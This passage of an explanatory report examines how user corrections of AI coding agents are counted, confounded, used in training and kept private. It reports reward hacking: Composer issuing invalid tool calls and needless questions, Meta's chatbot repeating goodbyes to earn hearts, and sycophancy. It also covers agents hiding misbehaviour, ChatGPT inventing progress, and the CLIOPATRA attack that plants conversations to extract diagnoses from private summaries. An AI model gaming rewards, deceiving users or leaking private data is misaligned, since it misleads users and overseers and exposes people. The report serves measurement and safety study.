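| Judge missed it | 90 | **210** | 300 |
| Total | 150 | 350 | 500 |

The two detectors together found 290 different acts (200 + 150 − 60), so both missed an estimated 210. A standard version of the formula that corrects for small samples gives a total of about 497, with a 95% interval from 417 to 576 that accounts only for chance.

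That interval assumes that every case on both lists is real. Suppose 50 of the 150 corrections were changes of mind, and the judge flagged none of them. The correct calculation would be 200 × 100 / 60, or about 333, so the false positives have inflated the estimate by half because they lengthen one list without adding to the overlap.

False positives on both lists have the opposite effect in this example, lowering the estimate. If 30 of the 60 shared cases were harmless actions that both users and the judge wrongly flagged, the correct calculation would be 170 × 120 / 30 = 680. Researchers therefore need to check a sample from each list, and from the overlap, before using the formula.

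The method also assumes that the detectors are independent, meaning that the judge is equally likely to find an act whether or not the user corrected it. A judge that reads the user's complaint clearly violates this assumption. Even a judge that never sees the complaint may find the same cases as users, because some misbehaviour is more obvious.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 misaligned acts, 200 blatant and 800 well hidden. The judge and the users each catch half of the blatant acts. The judge also catches 100 of the hidden ones and users catch 50, so the lists still contain 200 and 150 cases. If the judge and the users detect acts independently within each group, the lists will share about 56 cases. The formula then gives roughly 530 acts, little more than half the true number.

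Dependence can also make the estimate too high. If the judge looks mainly for false reports, while users mostly object when the AI doesn't follow their instructions, few acts will appear on both lists. With an overlap of 20, lists of the same sizes would give an estimate of 1,500 acts. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes both directions of bias and recommends at least three sources, because two lists alone aren't enough to show whether they are dependent. For coding agents, the code that programmers deleted without complaint could be a third source.

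*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) uses two automatic text classifiers. Because the classifiers probably tended to flag the same items, the paper treats its estimate as a check on what they miss rather than a count of the whole population. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested a related method on AI agents' logs and found that it could be badly wrong without any sign of this in its output.

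Deception is especially hard for this method to count. If an agent commits another 1,000 acts and conceals them so well that neither users nor the judge can detect any, the two lists and their overlap do not change, so the estimate remains 500.

Reviewers can test the estimate by closely reading a random sample of sessions that neither detector flagged. Suppose the logs in the example contain 10,000 sessions, with at most one misaligned act in each. If 210 acts escaped both detectors, reviewers should find about 11 in 500 unflagged sessions. If the logs contain 1,000 misaligned acts in total, they should find about 36. The reviewers would need access to the agent's commands and test results, since they could otherwise believe the same false reports that fooled the users.

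## Why correction rates differ between users, products and periods

A change in users, their tasks or the product around the model can change the correction rate even if the model behaves the same way. Anyone comparing correction rates between two models, products or months has to rule out these explanations before attributing a difference to the model.

A shift in the mix of users can by itself produce a misleading trend. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, newer users of Claude Code interrupted it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. If experienced users' share of turns rose from 30% to 60%, the overall interruption rate would rise from about 6.2% to 7.4%, even if neither group's rate changed.

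| | Experienced users' share of turns | New users interrupt | Experienced users interrupt | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 30% | 5% | 9% | 6.2% |
| Later, same model | 60% | 5% | 9% | 7.4% |
| Later, better model | 60% | 4.5% | 8.1% | 6.66% |

If one group of users accounts for 70% of turns and interrupts 5% of them, and another accounts for 30% and interrupts 9%, the overall interruption rate is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 9% = 6.2%. If the second group's share then grows to 60%, the overall rate rises to 7.4%, even though the model is the same and neither group interrupts more often. If the model also improved enough to cut both groups' rates by a tenth, the overall rate would still rise, to about 6.7%, which is an example of Simpson's paradox. With equal percentage cuts in both groups, the overall rate would fall below 6.2% only if the cuts were larger than about 16%.

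### Expertise

Experience with a tool is different from expertise at the task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at the task in that session on a five-point scale. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language is rated a beginner. An accountant can be rated an expert for knowing exactly which rules a script must enforce.

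Claude took about 12 actions in response to a typical prompt from an expert, compared with five for a novice. This difference alone could more than double the correction rate per turn. If one action in 100 leads to a correction in both groups, experts will make about 12 corrections in 100 turns and novices about five, even though Claude is equally reliable for both.

Much of that gap comes from differences in what experts and novices work on. When Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, task value, month, occupation and model family, each step up the scale came with 9% more actions per prompt, or about 41% over the four steps from novice to expert.

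Novices were also more likely to give up. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of novices' sessions failed without producing any code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Novices could therefore have a low correction rate even if many of their sessions fail.

These ratings can't show whether experts correct Claude more often. They were based partly on whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way around, so people who made many corrections were more likely to be rated as experts.

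SWE-chat's user types have the same weakness. Baumann and colleagues had a model sort sessions by the user's dominant behaviour:

- **Expert nitpickers** keep the same goal and make precise corrections to how the agent carries it out.
- **Vague requesters** give broad instructions and leave most decisions to the agent.
- **Mind changers** alter or reverse the goal partway through.
- **Other** covers sessions that are too short to judge or fit none of these descriptions.

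Expert nitpickers were the most common type, and accounted for 36.7% of sessions even when the agent wrote nearly all the committed code. Mind changers accounted for 4.6% of those sessions and 8.0% of the rest. The labels are only moderately reliable, since two people agreed on 71 of 90 sessions and the model matched the agreed human label in 69 of 100.

A simulation can vary the user's behaviour while keeping the model the same. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) tested four models with two simulated users, a neutral one and an expert nitpicker.

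| Model | Turns with the neutral user | Turns with the expert nitpicker | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 3.67 | 6.99 | 90% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.60 | 6.88 | 91% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.32 | 6.47 | 95% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2.39 | 2.97 | 24% |

With three of the models, conversations were nearly twice as long when the simulated user was fussier, while the choice among those models made far less difference. Some of the extra turns may have been new requirements rather than corrections, and real fussy users may be less persistent than simulated ones. Still, a company whose customers are mostly demanding specialists will probably see longer sessions with more corrections than one whose customers are easily satisfied.

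### Tasks, vague requests and changes of mind

The correction rate also depends on the task. Baumann and colleagues grouped prompts by topic and found the highest pushback rate, about three-quarters of prompts, in work on the visible part of websites and apps. Users can see a misplaced button at once, and they often have firm opinions about how a page should look. Users also pushed back and interrupted more after asking for code to be written than after asking for an explanation or a test.

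The mix of tasks changes over time. In Anthropic's expertise study, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in seven months, while the estimated value of the average session rose by 27%. Fewer repair jobs should mean fewer messages like "it still crashes", but more ambitious projects give the agent more chances to go wrong. If people give a better model harder work, the correction rate could stay flat even though the model has improved.

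Vague requests could raise the correction rate, because an agent that has to guess will sometimes guess wrong, or lower it, because a user with no firm expectations may accept whatever the agent produces. How users specify their wishes can also change which model ranks first. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) ranked five models by having them redo 58 recorded coding tasks for simulated users. The top model depended, for example, on whether users gave the details at the start or raised requests only when certain situations arose. A ranking based on one company's users may therefore not hold for another's.

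Changes of mind also count as corrections in SWE-chat. In one session, a user had the agent hide a command from a program's menu and later decided to remove the command. Few users are classed as mind changers, so people who keep switching goals probably don't account for most corrections. But their share doesn't measure how many corrections are changes of mind, because a user classed as an expert nitpicker can also reconsider once or twice.

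### Users who are wrong

Some users object because they are wrong about the facts or misunderstand what the system can do. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) identified eight kinds of apparent misconception about programming assistants in WildChat conversations. The models explicitly refused in only a minority of these cases. Sometimes they hedged or supplied an alternative without saying why, which could leave a user thinking that the model had ignored the request. Users must also revise their expectations as products change, so a new feature could lead to a temporary rise in mistaken complaints.

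In Huang's WildChat study, users who replied to a challenge from the assistant objected almost as often when the assistant was correct (19.3%) as when it was wrong (23.8%). Most of the challenges were correct, so the averages imply that roughly seven in ten objections were unjustified. This share is very uncertain. In a smaller sample that a second model labelled, only 11 of 28 objections were to correct challenges.

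The 19.3% comes from clear, explicit challenges that Huang selected, so it is also not an estimate for ordinary conversation. In a random sample of 50 challenges, the pushback rate was 8–10%. The figures also exclude people who left without replying, and people did this slightly more often after a challenge.

Even so, based on these figures, making a model less sycophantic could raise its correction rate. If a new version correctly challenged the false beliefs that the old one endorsed, and users reacted as they did to other correct challenges, pushback in those conversations would rise from about 12% to 19%.

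### Language, politeness and buttons

Comparisons between countries are difficult because most research on these logs covers only English conversations. Potts and Sudhof began with the 478,498 English conversations in WildChat, which left out more than half of its 1,039,785 conversations. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also removed non-English conversations.

A judge that works well in English may miss more objections in another language, or among people who object politely. "Could you possibly have another look at the tax rate?" can express the same dissatisfaction as "The tax rate is wrong", but it contains none of the usual cues. If users in each of two countries object in 10% of turns, and a judge finds 80% of the objections in one and 60% in the other, the measured rates will be 8% and 6%. Even in English, Huang's judge found only about 45% of the disagreements in a public test set.

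Products also give people different ways to object without writing anything. Users may be able to click an undo button instead of writing "put it back", or a regenerate button instead of writing "try again". Suppose users write 10 corrections in 100 turns, and a new undo button turns four of them into clicks. Those four messages no longer count as corrections or as turns, so the rate falls from 10% to 6 in 96, or 6.25%, even though the model has made just as many mistakes.

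Programmers can also change the code themselves. *SWE-Touch* found that users did so in 59% of SWE-chat sessions. Some of these changes replaced a stated correction, while others were just the programmer's share of the work. Such changes also complicate Tang and colleagues' comparison of code editors with the command line, because an editor makes it easy to fix a line by hand.

Correction rates also depend on when a product invites the user to step in. Claude Code has a mode that writes a plan before changing anything. In an early release of SWE-chat, 32% of interruptions came just as the agent finished planning and was about to start work. In a product without this step, the same users might object only after seeing the finished code, and the log would record a correction instead of an interruption.

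### How SWE-chat's figure changed

The share of turns with pushback or an interruption in SWE-chat rose from 44% in the April 2026 release to 50% in the September release. Baumann and colleagues used the same broad description of pushback for both figures, but the data changed greatly between releases.

| | April release | September release |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 6,000 | almost 18,000 |
| User prompts | 63,000 | 229,000 |
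| Prompts per session | 10.5 | 12.7 |
| Turns with pushback | 39% | 45.7% |
| Turns with pushback or an interruption | 44% | 50.2% |
| Sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the committed code | 41% | 41% |
| Agent-written code that was committed | 44% | 59% |

Part of the apparent rise can come from comparing figures that use different definitions. Comparing the April figure for pushback alone (39%) with the September figure that includes interruptions (50.2%) gives a rise of 11 points. With a consistent definition, the rise is six or seven points.

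New data could account for the whole rise. If the September release contains nearly all of the April sessions, with the same labels, the added prompts must have had a combined pushback rate of about 53% to raise the total to 50.2%. This estimate is rough because the rates cover only Claude Code, while the prompt counts cover every agent. The added sessions may come from different users, projects and models, and they were longer on average. A shift towards letting the agent write all the code doesn't explain the rise, because the share of such sessions was the same in both releases and pushback varied little with who wrote the code.

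Errors in the labels could also produce a rise of this size. Suppose the true rate is 40%, and the judge finds 80% of real objections and wrongly flags 20% of other messages. The measured rate will be 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 20% = 44%. If the judge wrongly flags 30% of other messages in the new data, the measured rate will be 50%, even though users object just as often. The same judge could produce more false alarms if, for instance, sessions became longer and harder to follow.

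The published totals can't separate these explanations. They also give little reason to think that agents got worse, since programmers kept a much larger share of the agents' code in the September release. A useful check would be to run the same judge on both sets of sessions and compare only the projects that appear in both.

### Making rates comparable

Researchers can remove some of this drift by using the same detector for every period, with the same model version, instructions and definition. If they replace the detector, they can relabel the old logs with the new one. But even an unchanged detector can become less accurate as users, languages and tasks change, so each period needs its own sample of human labels. SWE-chat's judge matched human labels on 79 of 100 messages, with a sampling margin of error of about eight percentage points. A check of this size could easily miss a change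 in accuracy large enough to explain the whole rise from 44% to 50%. Reducing the margin to two points would take about 1,600 labelled messages.

The measured change in corrections also depends on the denominator. From April to September, the share of turns in SWE-chat with pushback or an interruption rose from 44% to 50.2%, a relative increase of 14%. Sessions also became longer, so the number of such turns per session rose by about 38%, from 4.6 to 6.4. Reporting both figures shows the effect of longer sessions, but neither accounts for how much work the agent did. Corrections per action would help with that, although one action can be anything from reading a file to deleting a database.

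Comparing each user with their own past removes stable differences between users in temperament and standards, which can be large. Wang and colleagues tried to predict the satisfaction scores that people gave to individual responses in Chinese conversations. Reusing scores from the same person's history worked better than using general-purpose judges that read the response but knew nothing about the person. The correlation with the real scores was 0.33 for the history method and at most 0.21 for the judges.

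However, users gain experience, take on harder projects and learn how to phrase requests over time. Comparing the same users before and after a new model arrives also leaves out everyone who quit before then, who may have been the least satisfied with the old one.

Reweighting deals with changes in the mix of users. The analyst calculates a rate *r* for each group *g* and averages the rates with fixed weights *w*:

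adjusted rate = Σ *w*<sub>*g*</sub> *r*<sub>*g*</sub>.

In the example at the start of this section, the better model had interruption rates of 4.5% among new users and 8.1% among experienced ones. Weighting these groups at the original 70% and 30% gives an adjusted rate of 5.58%, a tenth below the original 6.2%, which correctly reflects the improvement. But reweighting adjusts only for differences that the analyst has measured. It also fails if the groups are defined partly by corrections, as they are in Anthropic's expertise ratings and SWE-chat's user types.

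A company can assign users to models at random instead of relying on measured differences, so that each model gets, on average, the same mix of experts, beginners, tasks and temperaments. Outside researchers can't do this with existing logs. In Baumann and colleagues' data, only one system answered each prompt, and programmers may have chosen that system because it suited the job.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the correction rate from 6.2% to 5.58%, a company running an experiment to compare two models would need about 23,000 turns with each if every turn were independent. It would need more in practice, because turns from the same user tend to be alike. Users may also object to a new model just because they were used to the old one.

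Randomisation can show that a model causes fewer corrections, but not that it misbehaves less. The model may ask more questions before acting, agree with users more readily or hide its failures better. Researchers would have to check what the agents did in both groups to tell these explanations apart.

Replaying recorded sessions with a different agent is a partial substitute for random assignment. The user's old messages may no longer fit what the new agent does, so Kim and colleagues had a language model infer what the user wanted, what they would accept and what prompted each request. A simulated user then reacts to the new agent based on these inferences. If the real user complained that the original agent saved its changes too early, the simulated user makes that complaint only if the new agent also saves too early.

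The researchers tested this on 89 sessions with two agents, one told to repeat the actions the real user had objected to and one told to avoid them. The agent told to avoid them scored better in 66% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The score combined how much of the work the agent completed with how many messages the user had to send. Three other simulators gave results between 51% and 56%, which were not clearly different from chance.

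The simulated users were still far from exact copies of the real ones. Their replies scored about 53 out of 100 for similarity to what the real users had written, and in about half of the replays they asked for work that the real user had never requested. The replays also covered only sessions in which the user had pushed back at least once, so they can help to compare agents but can't show how often people correct agents in ordinary use.

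## What happens when models are trained to avoid corrections

Developers can also train a model on users' corrections so that it gives fewer answers that users object to. The correction rate will probably fall, but it will then be weaker evidence of how the model behaves, because the model can get fewer corrections without serving users any better.

In the earlier example, 1,000 misaligned acts produced 300 reactions from users. Training could cut the reactions to 150 by halving the number of misaligned acts or by halving the share that users notice. A reward based on reactions is the same in both cases, so training may teach the model to hide its misbehaviour if that is easier to learn than behaving better. The model can also reduce reactions by agreeing with users or attempting less.

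### Cursor's live training

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, described how it trains its Composer model on customers' work. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain the process. "RL" is reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes behaviour more likely if it earned a reward. Each cycle has four steps:

1. Cursor releases a version of Composer and records how users respond to it.
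2. It collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from these interactions and converts the responses into rewards.
3. It uses the rewards to adjust the model.
4. It tests the new version and releases it if the tests show no significant decline.

A cycle takes about five hours, so the training data comes from the current model or one very close to it. Jackson and colleagues say older data would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. At that speed, a 30-day month could include up to 144 versions of Composer, so a monthly correction rate may not describe any one of them.

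Cursor tested the newly trained model by giving different users different versions. Users of the new model sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and response delays fell by 10.3%.

Cursor reported these figures for its own product without giving starting rates, sample sizes or margins of error. It doesn't say whether the percentages are relative. If 20% of responses had led to a dissatisfied follow-up, a relative fall of 3.13% would bring that to about 19.4%. Some of the fall could come from faster responses. Cursor also trains Composer on how users respond, so the follow-up figure probably overlaps with the reward. The figure is good evidence that the training reduced complaints, but weaker evidence that Composer behaved better.

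### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Composer found two ways to avoid bad scores without helping users. Developers call this reward hacking.

The first case involved tool calls, the commands an agent issues to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad outcomes. Jackson and colleagues don't say how the company discovered the problem.

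The second involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and Composer received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Suppose an edit earns +1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user rejects it, while a question earns 0. An edit with a 30% chance of being kept has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so asking a question scores better even if the request is clear.

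Composer learned to put off risky edits in this way. Jackson and colleagues report that its editing rate would have dropped steeply if left unchecked. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate.

Needless questions can make a correction rate look much better. Suppose users make 100 requests, and Composer edits the code each time. If users correct 10% of its edits on 70 easy tasks and 60% on 30 hard ones, they make 25 corrections. If Composer instead responds to every hard request with a question, users make only seven corrections, at least until they answer and it has to write the code, even though it is no better at the hard tasks. Some of the questions may be useful, so a developer would also need to check how many tasks Composer completes.

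Doing less can sometimes be an improvement. In September 2025 Cursor reported that a new version of Tab, its code-completion model, made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected fewer.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with, because real users object when a model fails them. They add that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want, but that is a big assumption. A company can monitor broken calls and a falling rate of edits, but a false report that all the tests passed may leave the user satisfied, so the reward could encourage it.

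### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

The clearest evidence of how optimisation affects a user signal comes from praise rather than corrections. Users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of its responses. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict these hearts. Across ten versions of the chatbot that hadn't been directly optimised for hearts, the predictor's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate at which users gave them.

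The researchers then used the predictor as a training reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions on at least a million live prompts each.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model optimised to earn hearts learned to say goodbye. The most heavily optimised version sometimes said it repeatedly to users who were still talking. For every 100,000 responses, that version earned about 28 more hearts than the baseline and produced about 2,080 more responses containing "bye". Both optimised versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and their safety scores fell.

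The predictor was still right that hearts would increase, but hearts had become a worse sign of a helpful answer because the model had learned to produce things that merely tend to accompany hearts. OpenAI had a related problem with its flattering GPT-4o update. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, the company said that rewards based on thumbs up and thumbs down had helped weaken the signal that limited sycophancy.

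### Does training on feedback improve models?

Feedback can still be useful for training despite the risk of reward hacking. A model can learn more from a user's explanation of what was wrong with an answer than from a heart reaction. Three groups of researchers have tested this on recorded conversations, with different results.

Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests that had led to negative feedback. In one version, the model saw the user's feedback, and in the other it saw only the request. They trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate the new answers. They tested these models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions written by people, and on 500 longer, more complex requests from real users in WildBench.

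| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, without → with feedback | WildBench, without → with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.7 → 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 → 6.86 | 28.0 → 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 → 5.86 | 49.0 → 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.7 → 31.8 |

Using the feedback helped in three of four cases on the short questions but hurt in all four on the complex ones. Vicuna's WildBench score even fell below the 26.0 it had before any training.

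The researchers suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, and that training a model to guess unspoken wishes makes it follow clear instructions less closely. For example, if someone asks for an email and then says "shorter, please", the model learns to answer the original request with a short email, which the next user may not want. Noise could also be part of the explanation, because in the researchers' test on whole conversations, human labels did not count about four in ten of the messages flagged by the detector as feedback.

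Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, got better results with a different design. They had a small Llama model rewrite its own answers using the user's feedback, and discarded rewrites that a separate reward model scored below the original. They then trained the model to prefer the remaining rewrites to the originals. During training, the model also saw a summary of the user's preferences, so it could learn to write short emails for someone who likes them without doing so for everyone.

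In a test on later conversations from 100 users, an AI judge preferred the original Llama model's answers to ChatGPT's 32.5% of the time. Training on rewrites made without feedback raised this to 46.3%, and using feedback raised it to 52.0%, so most of the gain didn't require feedback. On two standard tests, feedback added only 0.5 and 1.2 points.

The method gained 23.4 points on the user-based test with filtering, but only 2.5 without it. The users had been responding to ChatGPT, and the researchers replaced its answers with Llama's before training, so some of the complaints may not have applied to the answers the model was learning to improve.

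Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoided rewriting answers at all. Their method shows the model the user's next message and measures how this changes the probability it gives to each token of its earlier answer. If *p* is the probability without the message and *q* the probability with it, the training signal is

*A* = log(*q* / *p*).

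In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants a yes or no answer. The model answers yes but adds an explanation, and the user complains. If taking the complaint into account lowers the probability of a token in the explanation from 0.5 to 0.05, the training signal for that token is log(0.1) ≈ −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If the user's next message is about something else, it barely changes the token probabilities, so training has little effect. The method therefore doesn't need a separate detector to find corrections.

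Training the open model Qwen3-8B on about 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, which selects for signs of feedback, raised its scores on five measures by 0.8 to 2.6 points. Training it on the same number of random WildChat conversations raised three scores by 0.3 to 1.4 points but lowered the score for hard problems, including maths and coding, by 0.6. A smaller Qwen model improved more on one measure of general quality but also got worse on the hard problems.

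These differences in design may explain the favourable results, but the models and tests differ too much to say which difference matters most. None of the three studies measured whether real users corrected the trained model less often, or whether it misbehaved less. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users may reward evasive, misleading or rule-breaking answers, and that their method alone can't distinguish harmful from useful feedback.

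### Keeping the measure separate

Training models to avoid corrections can make corrections a weaker signal of misalignment, so there is a good case for using them only to find problems. OpenAI takes this approach to sentiment in its study of worsening moods, where Sheahan writes that sentiment is "not treated as a goal or optimization target". The problems found this way can reveal gaps in the Model Spec or guide safety work.

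In one of Sheahan's cases, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work in the background, which it couldn't do, and invented progress while the user waited for hours. Training the model to admit that it can't work in the background would fix the fault. If it were trained to avoid frustrating the user instead, it might learn to admit this, but it could also learn to write more soothing false progress reports.

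Even when these signals are kept out of training, they are only partly separate from model development, because companies also use them to decide what to release. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe how Cursor tests changes to the software around its models. Cursor tracks how much of the agent's code users keep, and uses a language model to look for signs of satisfaction in their replies. Choosing between two versions this way optimises for the measure much less strongly than training does, but a company that always picks the version with fewer complaints could still favour one that hides its failures.

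The main objection to keeping user corrections out of training is that it wastes information. If thousands of users report that an agent ignores their instructions and developers don't train on those reports, thousands more may have to make the same complaint. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, calls user feedback particularly valuable because users are responding to what the agent did in real tasks.

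One compromise is to train on some users' conversations and measure corrections only among a randomly chosen group of other users. This would show whether the improvement extends to people whose feedback the model never learned from. It wouldn't expose reward hacking, because a model that has learned to ask needless questions will ask those users too.

Another approach is to train on the mistake itself and leave the user's reaction out of the reward. For Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted hints at the point where the model had made a mistake, such as a list of the available tools after it had called one that didn't exist. Cursor then trained the model towards the behaviour the hint produced. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method is similar, but it uses the user's next message, which may be mistaken or unfair, instead of a hint about a known error.

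A developer can also use corrections without changing the model. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used session records and occasional user feedback to train a separate "critic" that scores coding agents' work. The critic's scores can serve as a training reward, but they can also be used to choose the best of several attempts. On a set of software problems where the choice mattered, choosing among eight attempts with the critic beat choosing at random by 15.9 percentage points. This method still favours attempts that the critic scores highly, including any with failures it doesn't detect, but it doesn't train the agent to exploit the critic's errors.

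A developer that trains on corrections needs a second measure that it never uses as a reward. For coding agents, the developer could regularly repeat Yang and colleagues' check, which compares an agent's reports of its work with the record of what it did. If training cut corrections by a third but false claims stayed as common as before, the agent would be getting fewer complaints without being more honest.

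## Counting corrections without exposing conversations

All of these measurements require people or programs to read real conversations, and corrections are often among the more private parts because users who object tend to explain what the work is for. Suppose the shop's programmer writes, "I said don't touch the orders table, Halden Bikes opens on Friday and Marta's refunds are in there." A researcher needs to know only that the programmer repeated a prohibition, but the message also contains a client's name, a launch date and a customer's first name.

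The incidents that matter most for safety are often the easiest to trace, because rare cases are especially hard to make anonymous. Thousands of people have told an agent that its code still crashes, so adding one more to the total reveals almost nothing. But if a report describes an agent that deleted a bicycle shop's orders two days before the shop opened, the owner and staff will recognise the case, and some customers might too.

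### Consent and redaction

For SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues use only sessions that programmers chose to log and publish, in repositories whose licences allow redistribution. Before release, they use Microsoft's Presidio to remove names, email addresses and phone numbers, and TruffleHog to remove access keys and other credentials. They don't collect images that users attached to prompts.

These steps protect other people better than they protect the programmer, whose identity may be easy to find from the accompanying public commit. Even for other people, the protection is incomplete. In the message above, the software should remove "Marta" but would leave the refunds, the orders table and the Friday opening. Marta hasn't agreed to have the log published, even if the programmer has.

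Which private conversations can be studied depends on companies' contracts and users' settings. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built to study conversations with Claude without having people read them. The published results cover the free and individual paid versions of Claude's chat service and exclude business customers.

In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside institutions design and run their own studies with this tool, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. One of them, the AI evaluation group METR, studied about 250,000 Claude Code conversations. According to Anthropic's appendix, these came from individual users who had agreed to let the company use their data to improve its models. The sample period included a model release, so METR could compare usage before and after it. The pilot again excluded conversations from business plans and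 the API.

A before-and-after comparison of this kind would suit a study of corrections, but the result would apply only to people like those in the sample. Companies may give agents riskier work, and people who refuse to share their data may have more sensitive projects. Either group's correction rate could be higher or lower than the sample's, and the sample can't show which.

### How Clio works

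Clio replaces conversations with short descriptions of large groups of them. It has six main steps:

1. **Sampling.** The analyst draws conversations at random. One method gives every conversation the same chance. The other draws individual replies from Claude and keeps the conversation that each came from, which favours long conversations.
2. **Extracting attributes.** A program records simple facts such as the number of turns. A small Claude model answers questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and has instructions to leave out names and other identifying details.
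3. **Clustering.** Another program turns each written answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings are close together. It then sorts them into groups, or clusters, sometimes thousands of them.
4. **Removing small clusters.** Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
5. **Summarising.** A larger Claude model reads 50 answers from a cluster and 50 similar ones from outside it, then writes a title and a two-sentence description of what sets the cluster apart.
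6. **Auditing.** A model scores each description for privacy from 1 to 5, and Clio removes those that contain private information.

The sampling method would affect any count of corrections. If the analyst samples replies, a conversation with 20 replies is about 20 times as likely to enter the sample as one with a single reply. Long conversations offer more chances for a correction, so the share of conversations containing a correction would be higher than if the analyst had sampled conversations directly.

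A researcher could count repeated prohibitions by adding a yes-or-no question at the second step, such as "Did the user repeat a prohibition because the assistant had broken it?" Clio already uses yes-or-no questions to select conversations on a given subject, and analysts can compare clusters by any attribute. The table shows how the programmer's message would be processed, using invented results.

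| Stage | What remains |
|---|---|
| Original message | "I said don't touch the orders table, Halden Bikes opens on Friday and Marta's refunds are in there." |
| Written attribute | The user asked for a discount feature for an online shop. |
| Yes-or-no attribute | Prohibition repeated: yes |
| Cluster title | Add features to online shops |
| Published figure | Users repeated a prohibition in 3% of these conversations. |

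The published figure doesn't mention Halden Bikes or Marta. It also doesn't show whether the agent renamed a column or deleted every order.

### Clio's accuracy and privacy tests

Anthropic staff compared 200 conversations with the small model's descriptions of them and judged 96% of the descriptions accurate. For the half drawn at random, the figure was 93%. The model's main error was leaving out some of the user's requests when a conversation was long and covered several subjects. Many coding sessions are like this, so a general summary could easily omit a repeated prohibition. The model should miss fewer prohibitions if it is asked about them directly.

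The researchers also generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known subjects in 15 languages. Clio put 94% of them in the right category out of 20, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy was 84% on a similar set about harmful subjects.

These tests show that Clio can identify a conversation's topic, which is easier than detecting whether the assistant broke an instruction. A correction attribute would need its own comparison with human labels. It would also cost more than the original attributes. Tamkin and colleagues estimated about $49 to process 100,000 conversations, but they assumed an average of 1,000 tokens each, far less than a long coding session.

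To test how well privacy was protected, the researchers had a model score 5,000 conversations at three stages. About 10% of the raw conversations contained information that could identify a person, a small group or a specific organisation. After the second step, this fell to about 1.5%. Almost all of the final cluster descriptions got the top privacy score, and none scored below 4. The scoring model was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples, about half of which contained fictional private details that the researchers had planted.

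This is good evidence that Clio rarely exposes anyone by accident. But it doesn't set a limit on what a determined person could learn, and the researchers say formal guarantees are hard to apply to such detailed written descriptions.

### An attack on private summaries

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested what such a person could extract. They built their own copies of Clio with four families of models and tried to discover the diagnosis in each of 100 artificial medical conversations. For each one, they ran the system once on a mix of that conversation and 1,000 real ones from WildChat.

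The researchers assumed that the attacker can open accounts, add conversations to the sample and read the published descriptions. The attacker also knows the system's models and minimum cluster size, as well as the target's age, gender and one symptom, and has a list of 47 possible diseases. The attacker plants conversations that end up in the same cluster as the target's conversation and manipulate the models into revealing what the target's conversation contains.

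| Models in the copy | Diagnoses found when the attacker always answered | Cases in which a cautious attacker answered | Cautious answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 81% | 65% | 98% |
| Gemma | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 39% | 17% | 100% |

A model that guessed from the age, gender and symptom alone was right 22% of the time. The paper's headline figure of 65% comes from the Qwen copy. Anthropic designed Clio's prompts for Claude, and the Claude copy leaked the least.

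The attack also became harder as the sample grew. Against the Claude copy, a cautious attacker who knew five symptoms answered in 26% of cases when the sample included 1,000 other conversations, but in only 2% when it included 100,000. All of those answers were right, so a few people would still have lost their privacy completely.

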